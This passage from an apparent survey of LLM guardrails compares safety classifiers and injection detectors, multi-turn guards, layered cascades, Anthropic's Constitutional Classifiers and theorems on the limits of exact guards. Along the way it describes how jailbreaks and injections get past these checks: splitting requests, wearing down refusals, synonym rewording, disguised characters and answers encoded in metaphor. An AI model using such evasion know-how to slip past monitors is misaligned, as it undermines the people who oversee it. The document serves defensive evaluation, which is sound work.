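Benchmark contamination means test material, or something very close to it, was in a model's training data. Young suggests it as a possible reason for Qwen3Guard's fall but acknowledges the study cannot prove it. Checking directly requires comparing the test with the training data, as Oblakov and colleagues did for their own guard. Young had no access to the guards' training data and could only infer contamination from the scores.

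The new prompts also differ from the public ones in style. JailbreakBench's harmful requests state their aim openly, while most of Young's hide it behind a plausible reason for asking. Averaged over all ten guards, the share of harmful prompts that the guards allowed was:

| Prompts | Number | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| New: business framing | 28 | 87.3% |
| New: emotional or social pressure | 10 | 82.2% |
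| New: research framing | 47 | 73.8% |
| Public: jailbreaks shared online | 401 | 45.9% |
| Public: JailbreakBench, by category | 100 | 7.8–24.4% |

The guards allowed nearly half of the jailbreaks shared online, which have been public since 2023, but far fewer of JailbreakBench's plain requests. The kind of prompt therefore makes a large difference, even among prompts that every developer could have trained on.

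Some of the labels are also open to dispute. One of the "boundary cases" that guards were expected to refuse is a request for ordinary safety advice about which household chemicals should never be mixed. In another new prompt, a customer asks for a refund after the return period because of a death in the family. The shop may well refuse the refund, but a guard trained to detect violence and weapons has no reason to flag the message, and the shop's rule on the payment tool would deal with it anyway. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), so they applied one standard consistently, but it may differ from the standard in the guards' own policies.

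Young's comparison mostly sets public, open prompts against new, disguised ones, so it cannot separate the effects of novelty and style. To do that, a tester would need both public and new prompts in each style. If Qwen3Guard did as well on new open requests as on public open ones, memorised prompts could not explain its fall. The small sample is a lesser problem, since Young puts the margin of error for 145 prompts at about 8 points, far too little to account for Qwen3Guard's result. But one author wrote the new prompts in styles expected to work, so the 33.8% figure is not an estimate of how Qwen3Guard would do against new attacks in general.

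Young also suggests that smaller guards may generalise better, partly because LlamaGuard-3-1B was more accurate than LlamaGuard-3-8B. The smaller model correctly classified more of the harmful prompts (57.6% against 21.8%) but far fewer of the harmless ones (64.1% against 97.3%). This looks more like a lower threshold for flagging prompts than a better ability to tell harmful from harmless ones, and the benchmark by Oblakov and colleagues ranked the larger model higher. When Young tried seven prompt formats with ShieldGemma-2B, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only about one point.

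### A fall from 1.000 to 0.000

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report an even larger fall in the F1 score of ProtectAI's 184-million-parameter injection detector, which they treat as evidence of memorisation. The detector scored a perfect 1.000 on 50 prompts that an LLM had written for their company, a mixture of injections, jailbreaks and harmless text, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. They were comparing it, among other detectors, with their company's own, GuardNet, which averages the scores of three small neural networks with 47 million parameters in total and takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

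The second test measured whether detectors flag harmful requests, but ProtectAI built its detector to find injections, which are attempts to override an application's instructions. JailbreakBench's harmful prompts ask for things such as a phishing e-mail or a defamatory article, and contain no injections. ProtectAI's detector flagged none of the 100 harmful prompts and one of the 100 harmless ones, which is roughly what an injection detector should do with such prompts. GuardNet had an advantage on this test because its training data included BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful content.

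New injections give a fair test of memorisation, and two other studies used them. In Rai's test, ProtectAI's detector caught nearly nine in ten of the newly generated injections. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested it on 1,000 newly generated injections in the language of medicine, law, finance and programming, mixed with 1,000 harmless texts, and measured an F1 of 0.910. The detector's training data may have included some of the attack patterns in the company's 50 prompts, as Neves and colleagues acknowledge, but the detector clearly does more than recognise old prompts.

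The zero is also hard to reconcile with the way the team describes its scoring. Neves and colleagues describe each JailbreakBench figure as the highest F1 that a detector reached at any threshold. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a threshold low enough to flag everything gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, so

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667.

Flagging every prompt sets a minimum for any detector's best F1 on this test, so the F1 of zero must come from a fixed threshold. GuardNet's best F1 was 0.714, barely better than flagging everything, and at that threshold it flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. On the company's 50 prompts, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 had increased its F1 from 0.77 to 0.92.

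A better way to measure the effect of familiar data is to leave a whole dataset out of training and test on it. Fomin (2026), cited by Neves and colleagues, compared this with the usual method of setting aside random examples from every dataset, and found that the usual method inflated AUC by up to 8.4 points. AUC, also called AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it does not depend on a threshold.

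### PIDS-Bench and harmless look-alikes

Shire and Kim tested seven detectors and, for comparison, a set of fixed rules. They trained the first three detectors in the table themselves, on data like that in the ordinary test, and used the other four as released. Thresholds also differ between these groups, so comparisons within a group are more reliable.

| Detector | F1, ordinary test | Recall, disguised text | F1, new subjects | False positives, look-alikes |
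|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and word-pair weights | 0.966 | 96.5% | 0.951 | 40.9% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 98.8% | 0.889 | 47.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 98.7% | 0.960 | 38.3% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 90.6% | 0.910 | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 97.0% | 0.795 | 80.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million) | 0.539 | 32.4% | 0.190 | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 48.4% | 0.792 | 18.0% |

The disguised text uses swapped, look-alike or invisible characters. The three trained detectors caught almost all of it, but their training data contained the same kinds of disguise, so this tests them only on known types of attack. The injections in the new subjects are newly written. DistilBERT scored an F1 of 0.889 on these subjects overall and caught over 99% of attacks in medical, legal and financial language. However, it caught only 43.5% of those in programming text, so it would miss most such attacks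 on a coding assistant.

The look-alikes are 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Many discuss computer security or the design of system prompts. One is a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attempts to change the model's role, and the word-weighting detector gave it an 85% probability of being an injection. The fixed rules caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test, yet they flagged 22.9% of the look-alikes. Phrases such as "system prompt" appear both in attacks and in discussions of how to stop them.

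Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. The DeBERTa-v3 detector scored about a third of the look-alikes above 0.9, as confidently as it scored real attacks. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds in five training runs of each of their three detectors, looking for an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the 872 look-alikes taken from public conversation collections. No detector met both targets in any run. The lowest average false-positive rate at that F1 was 22.6%.

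They then tried to train the problem away by adding 419 harmless look-alikes to the training data.

| Detector | Look-alikes | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Written by the team | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | From public conversations | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | Written by the team | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT | From public conversations | 46.1% | 39.0% |

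The added examples resembled the team's own look-alikes and helped the detectors little with prompts from other sources, so a test containing only those look-alikes would have made the problem appear solved. Increasing the number of added examples from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples from public conversations, which might work better. The experiment shows that testing a guard on material similar to its training examples can make its false-positive rate, as well as its recall, look better than it is.

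Formatting caused still more false alarms. The team put harmless look-alikes into a data format resembling tool output, surrounded them with other text, or added a heading like a system prompt's. The DeBERTa-v3 detector flagged 81.1% of these altered texts. An agent's guard regularly receives text in such formats, although most of it would not be about prompt injection.

These rates don't predict how often the shop's customers would trigger a false alarm, since few of them ask about system prompts. On ordinary harmless text, the DeBERTa-v3 detector's false-positive rate was 1.2%. A company that sells security software, however, should expect many harmless questions that resemble attacks. The benchmark covers only single messages in English, and its attacks do not change in response to the detector.

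### Attacks spread over several messages

A guard that judges each message alone can miss an attack whose parts all look harmless, and Parapet's conversation score misses it too when no message matches a rule. A stateful guardrail instead keeps a record of how the conversation develops. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, compute three signals after each turn:

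- Drift (D) measures how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose. The software turns the stated purpose and a summary of the conversation so far into vectors, and D is (1 − their cosine similarity) / 2.
- Accumulation (A) measures how much the model has revealed about each person or organisation, with more weight on sensitive facts. It rises faster as the picture nears completion.
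- Compliance (C) rises when the model's refusals become less frequent over the last six turns.

All three run from 0 to 1, and the default score is

risk = 0.35 × D + 0.45 × A + 0.20 × C.

Suppose someone asks a company's assistant about one employee, and the system tracks six equally sensitive facts, such as role, location and schedule. The formula for A multiplies the share of the total weight revealed by the square of the share of facts revealed. Because the facts have equal weight, A is the cube of the share of facts revealed, which is (4/6)³, or 0.30, after four facts and 0.58 after five. If D is 0.2 and C is 0.7 throughout, the fifth answer raises the risk from 0.34 to 0.47 and crosses the default warning level of 0.45, even if no single answer looks dangerous.

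The formula worked poorly in tests. Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 conversations with eight user messages each. Half were attacks of three types: splitting a forbidden request into parts, wearing down the model's refusals, and collecting facts about a target. The other half were harmless conversations on matching topics. The equal length keeps a program from identifying attacks just by counting messages. That method gets a perfect score on CoSafe, an older collection in which every gradual attack has three user messages and every comparison conversation has one.

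The team then made a second version with more varied wording by having GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of each of the 75 sentence templates used to build the conversations. Everything else stayed the same. The last column shows the share of harmless conversations flagged at a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks.

| Method | AUROC, original | AUROC, paraphrased | False positives, paraphrased |
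|---|---|---|---|
| Default formula | 0.598 | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| Drift alone | 0.553 | 0.616 | 70.8% |
| Small network, order of turns ignored | 0.787 | 0.799 | 71.7% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole conversation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0% |

CRA-Net is a network with about 52,000 parameters that processes the signals turn by turn. Its AUROC was nearly perfect on the original conversations and 0.164 lower on the paraphrased ones. CRA-Net DA is the same network with an extra training goal, which discourages it from encoding the type of attack and so from learning the quirks of each type. Its AUROC was the same on both sets of conversations, as was that of GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted to judge the full text.

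The steady 0.919 is partly a coincidence, because CRA-Net DA's AUROC rose from 0.534, close to guessing, to 0.735 for split requests but fell slightly for the other two types. Mishra and colleagues trained the networks afresh for the second version, and its training and test conversations draw on the same pool of paraphrases. The comparison therefore measures how well each method learns from more varied wording, but not how well a trained network handles phrases that were absent from its training data.

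CRA-Net DA was much worse at detecting unfamiliar types of attack. The team added two more types, for a total of five, and tested the network on each type after training it on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.647. It was perfect for attacks that wear down refusals but only 0.259 for attacks that split up a request, so the network usually ranked harmless conversations as riskier than those attacks.

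The ranking results were more encouraging on human-written attacks. CRA-Net DA had an AUROC of 0.929 on 750 gradual attacks from CoSafe and 222 ordinary chats, all with three user messages, without any training on that data. But the attacks and the chats came from different collections, so the network may have partly been telling the collections apart. With the threshold chosen on the generated conversations, the basic CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%.

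Mishra and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on ordinary chats instead, and report that CRA-Net DA then caught every attack in the generated test with no false alarms on 1,000 chats. At a threshold of 0.476, the network reportedly caught 90% of the attacks and flagged every chat, while at 0.492 it caught 100% and flagged none. These figures need checking, because raising the threshold can only remove flags and so cannot increase recall on the same data. Even if the second result is right, raising the threshold by just 0.016 changes the false alarm rate from 100% to zero.

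Existing guard models did well when they received the whole conversation. Without training on this benchmark, Llama Guard 3-1B had an AUROC of 0.996 on the generated conversations, and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had 0.992. On the human-written attacks, Llama Guard's AUROC fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard's was 0.997. The 0.997 figure is doubtful because the study also lists a 100% false-positive rate for Qwen3Guard at 90% recall, and the two figures cannot both be correct.

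The timings that Mishra and colleagues report for CRA-Net don't show much of a saving, although they present it as the lighter option. For an eight-turn conversation, the network itself needs only 0.2 milliseconds, but computing the signals it depends on takes 73 milliseconds per turn, while Llama Guard takes 84 to read the entire conversation. After 128 turns, computing the signals takes 1,743 milliseconds per turn. For short conversations, a developer could therefore start by giving an ordinary guard model the full transcript, and test it on attacks that people wrote.

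## Combining checks and the price in false alarms

Every guard misses some attacks, so an operator may run two. How much a second guard helps depends on how often it fails on the same requests as the first, and on what the application does when the two disagree.

### Parallel checks and cascades

Suppose guard A misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, while guard B misses 20% and wrongly flags 2%. In a parallel arrangement, both guards check every request, and the application blocks it if either guard flags it. An attack gets through only if both guards miss it:

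P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Suppose a system blocks anything that either check A or check B flags, and that A misses 10% of attacks and B misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the system misses 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%, of attacks. If B misses everything that A misses, the combined miss rate stays at 10%. The system also produces the false alarms of both checks. If their false-positive rates are 1% and 2% and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%.

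In a cascade, a check that uses little compute screens every request and passes doubtful ones to a check that uses more. If the second check makes the final decision, the application blocks a request only when both checks flag it. This reverses the effect on errors, so most false alarms disappear but an attack gets through if either check misses it. The results below are for the shop's daily traffic of 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless requests.

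| Arrangement | Errors | Attacks stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | – | 90 | 999 |
| B alone | – | 80 | 1,998 |
| Block if either flags | Independent | 98 | 2,977 |
| Block if either flags | Fully overlapping | 90 | 1,998 |
| Block only if both flag | Independent | 72 | 20 |
| Block only if both flag | Fully overlapping | 80 | 999 |

Because attacks are rare, running the guards in parallel stops at most eight more attacks than A alone, but it blocks about 1,000 to 2,000 more customers.

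A cascade works better if the cheap guard has a low threshold, since a false alarm at that stage costs only a further check. If A missed just 1% of attacks but flagged 10% of harmless requests, a cascade ending in B would stop 79 attacks and block about 200 harmless requests, provided the errors were independent. That is nearly B's recall with a tenth of its false alarms. The average computing cost per request is

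cost = c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two checks and e is the share of requests that reach the second. A user whose request reaches both checks waits for both, while parallel checks take only as long as the slower one.

Other cascades let the cheap check block whatever it recognises and send everything else to the costly one. They give the same verdicts as parallel checks. As with SAFESHIELD, though, harmless requests still go on to the costly check, so the shop would save almost no money.

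### Why guards miss the same attacks

Real guards usually fall somewhere between independence and full overlap. If a and b are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then

P(both miss) = ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)).

For A and B, the combined miss rate is 0.02 + 0.12ρ, so a correlation of 0.25 raises it from 2% to 5%. To work out ρ, an operator has to run both guards on the same labelled attacks and count those that both miss, because two published recall figures are not enough. Out of 1,000 attacks, independent guards would both miss about 20, so a count of 70 would show that the guards largely miss the same attacks.

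Shared training data is one likely reason that different guards miss the same attacks. Many developers use the same public collections, so if a style of attack is missing from those collections, none of their guards is trained to detect it. Distillation links guards even more closely, because a smaller guard trained to copy a larger one also learns its mistakes.

Guards can also learn the same labelling errors. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, describe a commercial guard that FutureAGI trained partly on public data, including the chat collection ToxicChat. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro review the labels and checked samples of its changes themselves. Gemini changed 10,079 of 48,218 text labels, 9,738 of them from harmful to harmless. They found that many original labels reflected keywords rather than context. If they are right, guards trained on the uncorrected data will tend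 to raise false alarms about the same harmless texts.

Checks that use different information should miss fewer of the same attacks. For example, a tool-call gate that looks up who placed an order does not depend on the wording that got past a text guard.

### GuardrailAgent and 1,440 reworded attacks

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many attacks got past each step of a layered system. The system's input check first compares a prompt with about 2,400 stored prompts, most of them known jailbreaks, and blocks close matches. An LLM then compares the remaining prompts with summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks. If a prompt passes both steps, the main model answers it, and an output check compares the answer with about 900 stored answers from earlier jailbreaks. When the output check catches an attack that the input check missed, the system adds the prompt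 to its stored prompts.

To test the system against rewording, the team took 1,440 jailbreak prompts and had GPT-4o-mini replace words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds. The table compares the results with those for the original prompts, whose counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Stage | Original prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the comparison with stored prompts | Not reported | 232 (16.1%) |
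| Passed the whole input check | About 99 (6.9%) | 48 (3.3%) |
| Produced a harmful answer | About 71 (4.9%) | 20 (1.4%) |

The LLM step caught 184 of the 232 prompts that had passed the comparison, but those prompts had been reworded only to evade the comparison. The rewording software stopped changing a prompt as soon as its similarity score fell below the threshold, and it never used the LLM's verdict or the main model's answer. An adaptive attacker facing the whole system would keep rewording until a prompt produced a harmful answer.

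The reworded prompts also succeeded less often than the originals. Chang and colleagues suggest that the synonyms may have damaged the features that made the jailbreaks work. An attacker could keep the original wording where it worked better and would then succeed at least 71 times, so 1.4% is far too low an estimate of an adaptive attacker's success rate.

The target was ChatGLM3-6B, an old, small model that the team chose for its weak built-in safety. A newer model would probably refuse more of the prompts that got through, but it might also understand garbled requests that ChatGLM could not follow.

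The output check added little. Among the jailbreaks that made ChatGLM produce unsafe answers, the input check missed 13.7%, and the output check caught only 15.9% of those misses. This raised the overall detection rate from 86.3% to 88.5%. Meta's Llama Guard 4 similarly missed 40.8% of the prompts and caught only 13.7% of those misses when it checked the answers. The study does not report how well either output check performs on all the answers, so the output checks could be weak in general, or they could tend to miss the same attacks as the input checks.

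Another reason GuardrailAgent detected so many attacks on the full test (93.9%) is that the 30 papers include the ones that introduced several of those attacks, such as AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP. Even so, it detected only about 76% of the attacks on ChatGLM that used PAIR, in which an attacking model refines its prompts through repeated attempts.

The system flagged 16 of 1,000 harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 flagged one. At these rates, the system would block about 1,600 of the shop's customers a day and Llama Guard 4 about 100. One false alarm was a request for a day's itinerary in Rome. It matched a stored "jailbreak" that was also a request for a travel itinerary, so the mistake appears to come from the public collection where the team found the stored prompt.

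The checks are also slow and expensive. The input check took 6.8 seconds on average and the output check 3.6, and most of that time was spent waiting for a hosted model. A request that goes through both checks costs about $0.009, or roughly $900 a day for the shop.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two guards that Anthropic built for its Claude models. The guards cover a narrow range of harm, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model generates training examples from the list, and software then translates, paraphrases and disguises them.

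One guard checks the user's input. The other scores the answer after every token and stops it as soon as the score exceeds a threshold, so users can start reading before the answer is complete. This second guard is trained to predict the label of the whole answer at each token, so it learns to recognise a harmful answer from its opening.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. One seemed to succeed only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output guard had flagged the answer.

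That version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was far too strict for general use. Sharma and colleagues then trained cheaper guards with a longer list of permitted subjects and a constitution on chemical weapons. The two sets of results belong to different systems:

| | Version attacked by outsiders | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 4,720 hours of human attempts | Automated jailbreaks |
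| Result | No universal jailbreak | Over 95% blocked, against 14% without the guards |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the guards |
| Added computing cost | Not reported | 23.7% |

The 0.38 points come from 5,000 conversations, so they represent a net increase of 19 refusals. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the outsiders' prompts to measure each layer of the stricter version. With only Claude's own safety training, about 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input guard cut this to 2%, and adding the output guard as well cut it to 0.5%. The output guard therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had passed the input guard, a much larger share than GuardrailAgent's output check stopped. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison,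 but Anthropic trained its input guard specifically to block attempts to disguise the answer from the output guard.

### A cascade that judges the whole exchange

Two kinds of attack still worked. One split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, and the other had the model answer in a code or metaphor that only made sense alongside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks can make the model's answers worse. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

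Anthropic's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the question. Outsiders found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair of guards. The new rate is about half the old one, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust and each discovery were independent, a gap at least this large in the new classifier's favour would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The new classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

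Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade to reduce compute. A small classifier checks all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a larger one, which makes the final decision. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one. If the larger one uses 1 unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share in the paper. The team reports that the new system uses 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. However, a factor of three comes from a newer, more efficient second-stage model, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade.

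The outsiders in the bounty program found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of their methods got the model to answer every question in full detail. But according to a footnote, expert testers working outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with considerable effort and automated tools. Whether a bounty program finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends on who takes part and how long they try.

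The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As the main model writes, it computes lists of numbers called activations. At each token, the probe computes a score as a weighted sum of these numbers, as an encoder classifier does with its vector for a whole text. The main model has already done most of the computation, so the probe adds very little. During training, the software averages the score over a window of consecutive tokens so that one unusual word isn't enough to make the whole answer count as harmful. With a window of 16 tokens, a score of 8 on one token and −2 on the other fifteen gives an average of about −1.4, which still indicates a harmless answer.

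If the probe flags an exchange, a second stage combines a probe's score with a separate classifier's score. The two appear to pick up different signals. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the combination did better than either alone, as expected if their errors overlap only partly.

The final system uses less than one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needs. Anthropic ran it on real traffic without acting on its results, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In over 1,700 hours of attempts to bypass it, no tester found a single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

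These are the best published results for a layered guardrail, but they come from the company that built it, and the low flag rate partly reflects the narrow subject. Few people ask about nerve agents, so a guard for that subject can leave almost all traffic unflagged. A business that wants to detect fraud or abuse lacks this advantage. A developer who rents a hosted model usually cannot build a probe, because the provider does not expose the activations.

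The two papers describe refusing a flagged request or stopping the answer midway. Anthropic's current products may respond differently, for example by rerouting the request.

### Security against usability

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue that any attempt to make a guardrail let fewer harmful texts through must also make it less useful, slower or more prone to false alarms. They tested commercial services, small classifiers and general LLMs prompted to act as guards. All five authors work at Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the services they tested.

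The paper gives F1 scores even for collections of harmless prompts. If such a collection contains no harmful prompts, precision for the "harmless" label is always 1, so F1 = 2r / (1 + r), where r is the share of prompts allowed. The share blocked is then

1 − r = 1 − F1 / (2 − F1).

The two middle columns of the table use this formula. PHTest contains harmless prompts that look dangerous, and the role-play prompts are a public collection of everyday instructions that give the model a role.

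| Guard | F1 on attacks (WildJailbreak) | PHTest prompts blocked | Role-play prompts blocked | Time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0.162 | 0% | 1% | 0.07 s |
| Llama Guard | 0.636 | 6% | 5% | 0.96 s |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.785 | 12% | 94% | 0.20 s |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.819 | 5% | 1% | 1.04 s |
| Enkrypt AI's service | 0.843 | 15% | 1% | 0.05 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.895 | 25% | 5% | 8.59 s |
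| NeMo Guardrails | 0.917 | 13% | 18% | 0.69 s |

There is a rough trade-off, since the guards that scored best on attacks blocked more of the PHTest prompts than Azure did. Bedrock's F1 of 0.112 on the role-play prompts means that it blocked about 94% of them.

However, the results don't support the word "must". Lowering a single guard's threshold can only add false alarms, but replacing it with a better guard can both catch more attacks and raise fewer false alarms. GPT-4o beat Bedrock on all three accuracy measures in the table, though it took five times as long. Extra time doesn't guarantee better results. When Kumar and colleagues asked Mistral Large to reason step by step instead of just giving it a detailed policy, its F1 on WildJailbreak fell from 0.929 to 0.842, it blocked more of the PHTest prompts, and each check took about five times as long.

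Enkrypt's own results need particular caution because members of the team also created three of the five attack collections. On one of these, a set of long jailbreaks, Enkrypt's service scored a perfect 1.000 and the next best guard scored 0.840. On WildJailbreak, which outside researchers built, several other guards scored higher than Enkrypt's. The products and models date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking may no longer hold.

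### Decision models as a cheap stage

A newer product may lower the cost of checking messages. Goldstuck, in *Signpost*, describes Jev, a "decision model" that the start-up TypeSafe AI launched in September 2026. The developer supplies a question and the permitted answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens. If each of the shop's 100,000 daily messages came to 500 tokens with the policy included, checking them all would cost about $2.10 a day, compared with $200 in input charges for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

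Speed is harder to establish. Cloudflare measured 39 milliseconds for its own decision model and 524 for Jev, but Cloudflare is a competitor.

*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. Red Hat supplies some of the guardrails tested, as Enkrypt did in its own comparison, so a buyer should repeat the test on independent data before relying on the ranking.

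Abnormal's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* shows why a low price is not enough. The email security company tested 40 models, most of them decision models, on 1,985 synthetic emails based on difficult real cases. When Abnormal set each model's threshold so that 99% of flagged emails were attacks, most models caught only a small fraction of the attacks. OpenAI's decision service did much better than most. At the same thresholds, precision would be lower in an inbox where attacks are rarer than in the test.

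A cheap decision model therefore makes more sense for the shop as the first stage of a cascade than as the only check. With a low threshold, it could send suspicious messages to a slower guard, and each false alarm would cost a fraction of a cent instead of turning a customer away.

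## What has been proved about the limits of guardrails

Tests measure how often a particular guard fails, but they cannot show whether better engineering could produce a guard that makes no mistakes. Several papers claim to prove that it couldn't, at least for some policies, but their assumptions differ widely, and one of the proofs does not support its author's conclusion.

### Policies that a program can decide

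In these proofs, a policy on a model's replies is the set of texts it forbids. The policy is decidable if some program, given any text, always finishes and correctly reports whether the text is in the set. For example, "No reply may contain the word 'ibuprofen'" is decidable because a program can search the whole reply for the word.

Now suppose the shop's assistant also writes code, and the policy forbids any program that would ever delete a customer record. A program that runs for an hour without deleting a record might still delete one later. A checker that reads the code can judge many programs correctly, but no checker can judge them all correctly. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, deletes a record if the checker returns "safe", and does nothing otherwise. Either result from the checker would then be wrong.

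Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, apply this distinction to guardrails. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Their main theorem is that, for a model that can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

If the policy is decidable, the program that decides it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists. To decide whether a text is forbidden, a program can try prompts and random settings in turn until the model produces that text, then run the guard on the prompt and the text. The search always ends because the model can produce every text, and the guard always classifies the text correctly, so the policy is decidable.

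If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts, because a guard with only finitely many errors could be made exact by adding a list of corrections, which would decide the policy. It follows that a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Both results hold whether the guard is a regex or a large language model.

| Forbidden outputs | Decidable? | Reason |
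|---|---|---|
| Texts containing a banned phrase | Yes | A program can read the text once |
| Programs that delete a record within 1,000 steps | Yes | A checker can run the program for 1,000 steps |
| Programs that ever delete a record | No | Every checker is wrong about some program |
| False statements of arithmetic with addition only | Yes | Presburger published a method in 1930 |
| False statements of arithmetic with addition and multiplication | No | Gödel's theorem of 1931 |

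A regular set is a set of texts that a finite automaton can check for membership. The automaton reads a text one character at a time and stores only its current state, such as "the last three characters were 'ibu'", out of a fixed number of possible states. It takes one step per character and always finishes with the right answer. A rule checked this way can use a little context, for example by banning a word unless a particular second word comes directly after it.

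The undecidable policies in the paper concern what a text means or does. Gödel showed that no program can list every true statement of ordinary arithmetic without also listing false ones. No guard can therefore block every false statement of arithmetic and pass every true one, because a program could produce such a list by running every statement through the guard and keeping those that passed.

For policies about programs, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adapts Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide a property of what programs do, unless every program has that property or none does. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, some of which are easy to check, such as the paper's example of whether a description has at most 100 states. Amer and colleagues prove their version by taking any program P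 and building a second one that runs P silently and performs a harmful action if P finishes. A checker for harmful actions would then reveal whether P ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine this in every case.

Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages that lead a reader to do harm, but only for an imaginary reader who has unlimited time and memory and follows every instruction exactly. They point out that this is not a theorem about persuasion. The paper also does not prove that "gives medical advice" is undecidable. That phrase defines a set of texts only once someone has settled whether each possible text counts, and those choices determine whether a program can decide the resulting policy.

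### Why the theorem sets no minimum error rate

Real models stop at a length limit, so they have a finite number of possible outputs, and a complete list of the forbidden ones would be an exact guard. The theorem therefore does not rule out an exact guard for these models. The list would be too long for anyone to write, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^2,500 different sequences of 500 tokens. The theorem leaves open whether a compact exact guard exists for a given policy.

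Even without a length limit, a guard's errors can fall almost entirely on texts that nobody ever sees. For any probability distribution of outputs and any small positive number δ, some finite set of texts accounts for more than 1 − δ of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks an output with probability less than δ. With δ = 0.001, the shop would wrongly block fewer than 100 of its 100,000 daily replies on average, although the guard would still be wrong about infinitely many texts. Building this guard requires judging every text in the finite set correctly, and no single method can do that for every such set if the policy is undecidable. The example shows only that the theorem does not rule out an arbitrarily low average error rate.

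Attackers do not draw their outputs from the ordinary distribution. If attackers account for a share α of uses, get a forbidden text past the guard with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time they succeed, then

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ.

In the shop, α is 0.001. If σ is 5% and λ is $500, the expected loss is at least 2.5 cents per request, or $2,500 a day, however accurate the guard is on ordinary messages. The bound holds for decidable policies too.

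The paper also explains why checks on actions can succeed where checks on text cannot. No guard can always tell from a program's text whether the program will ever delete a record, but a monitor that sees every action and can stop it can block all deletions and nothing else. The same difficulty arises when the action is sending text, such as an e-mail, and the policy concerns what the text means.

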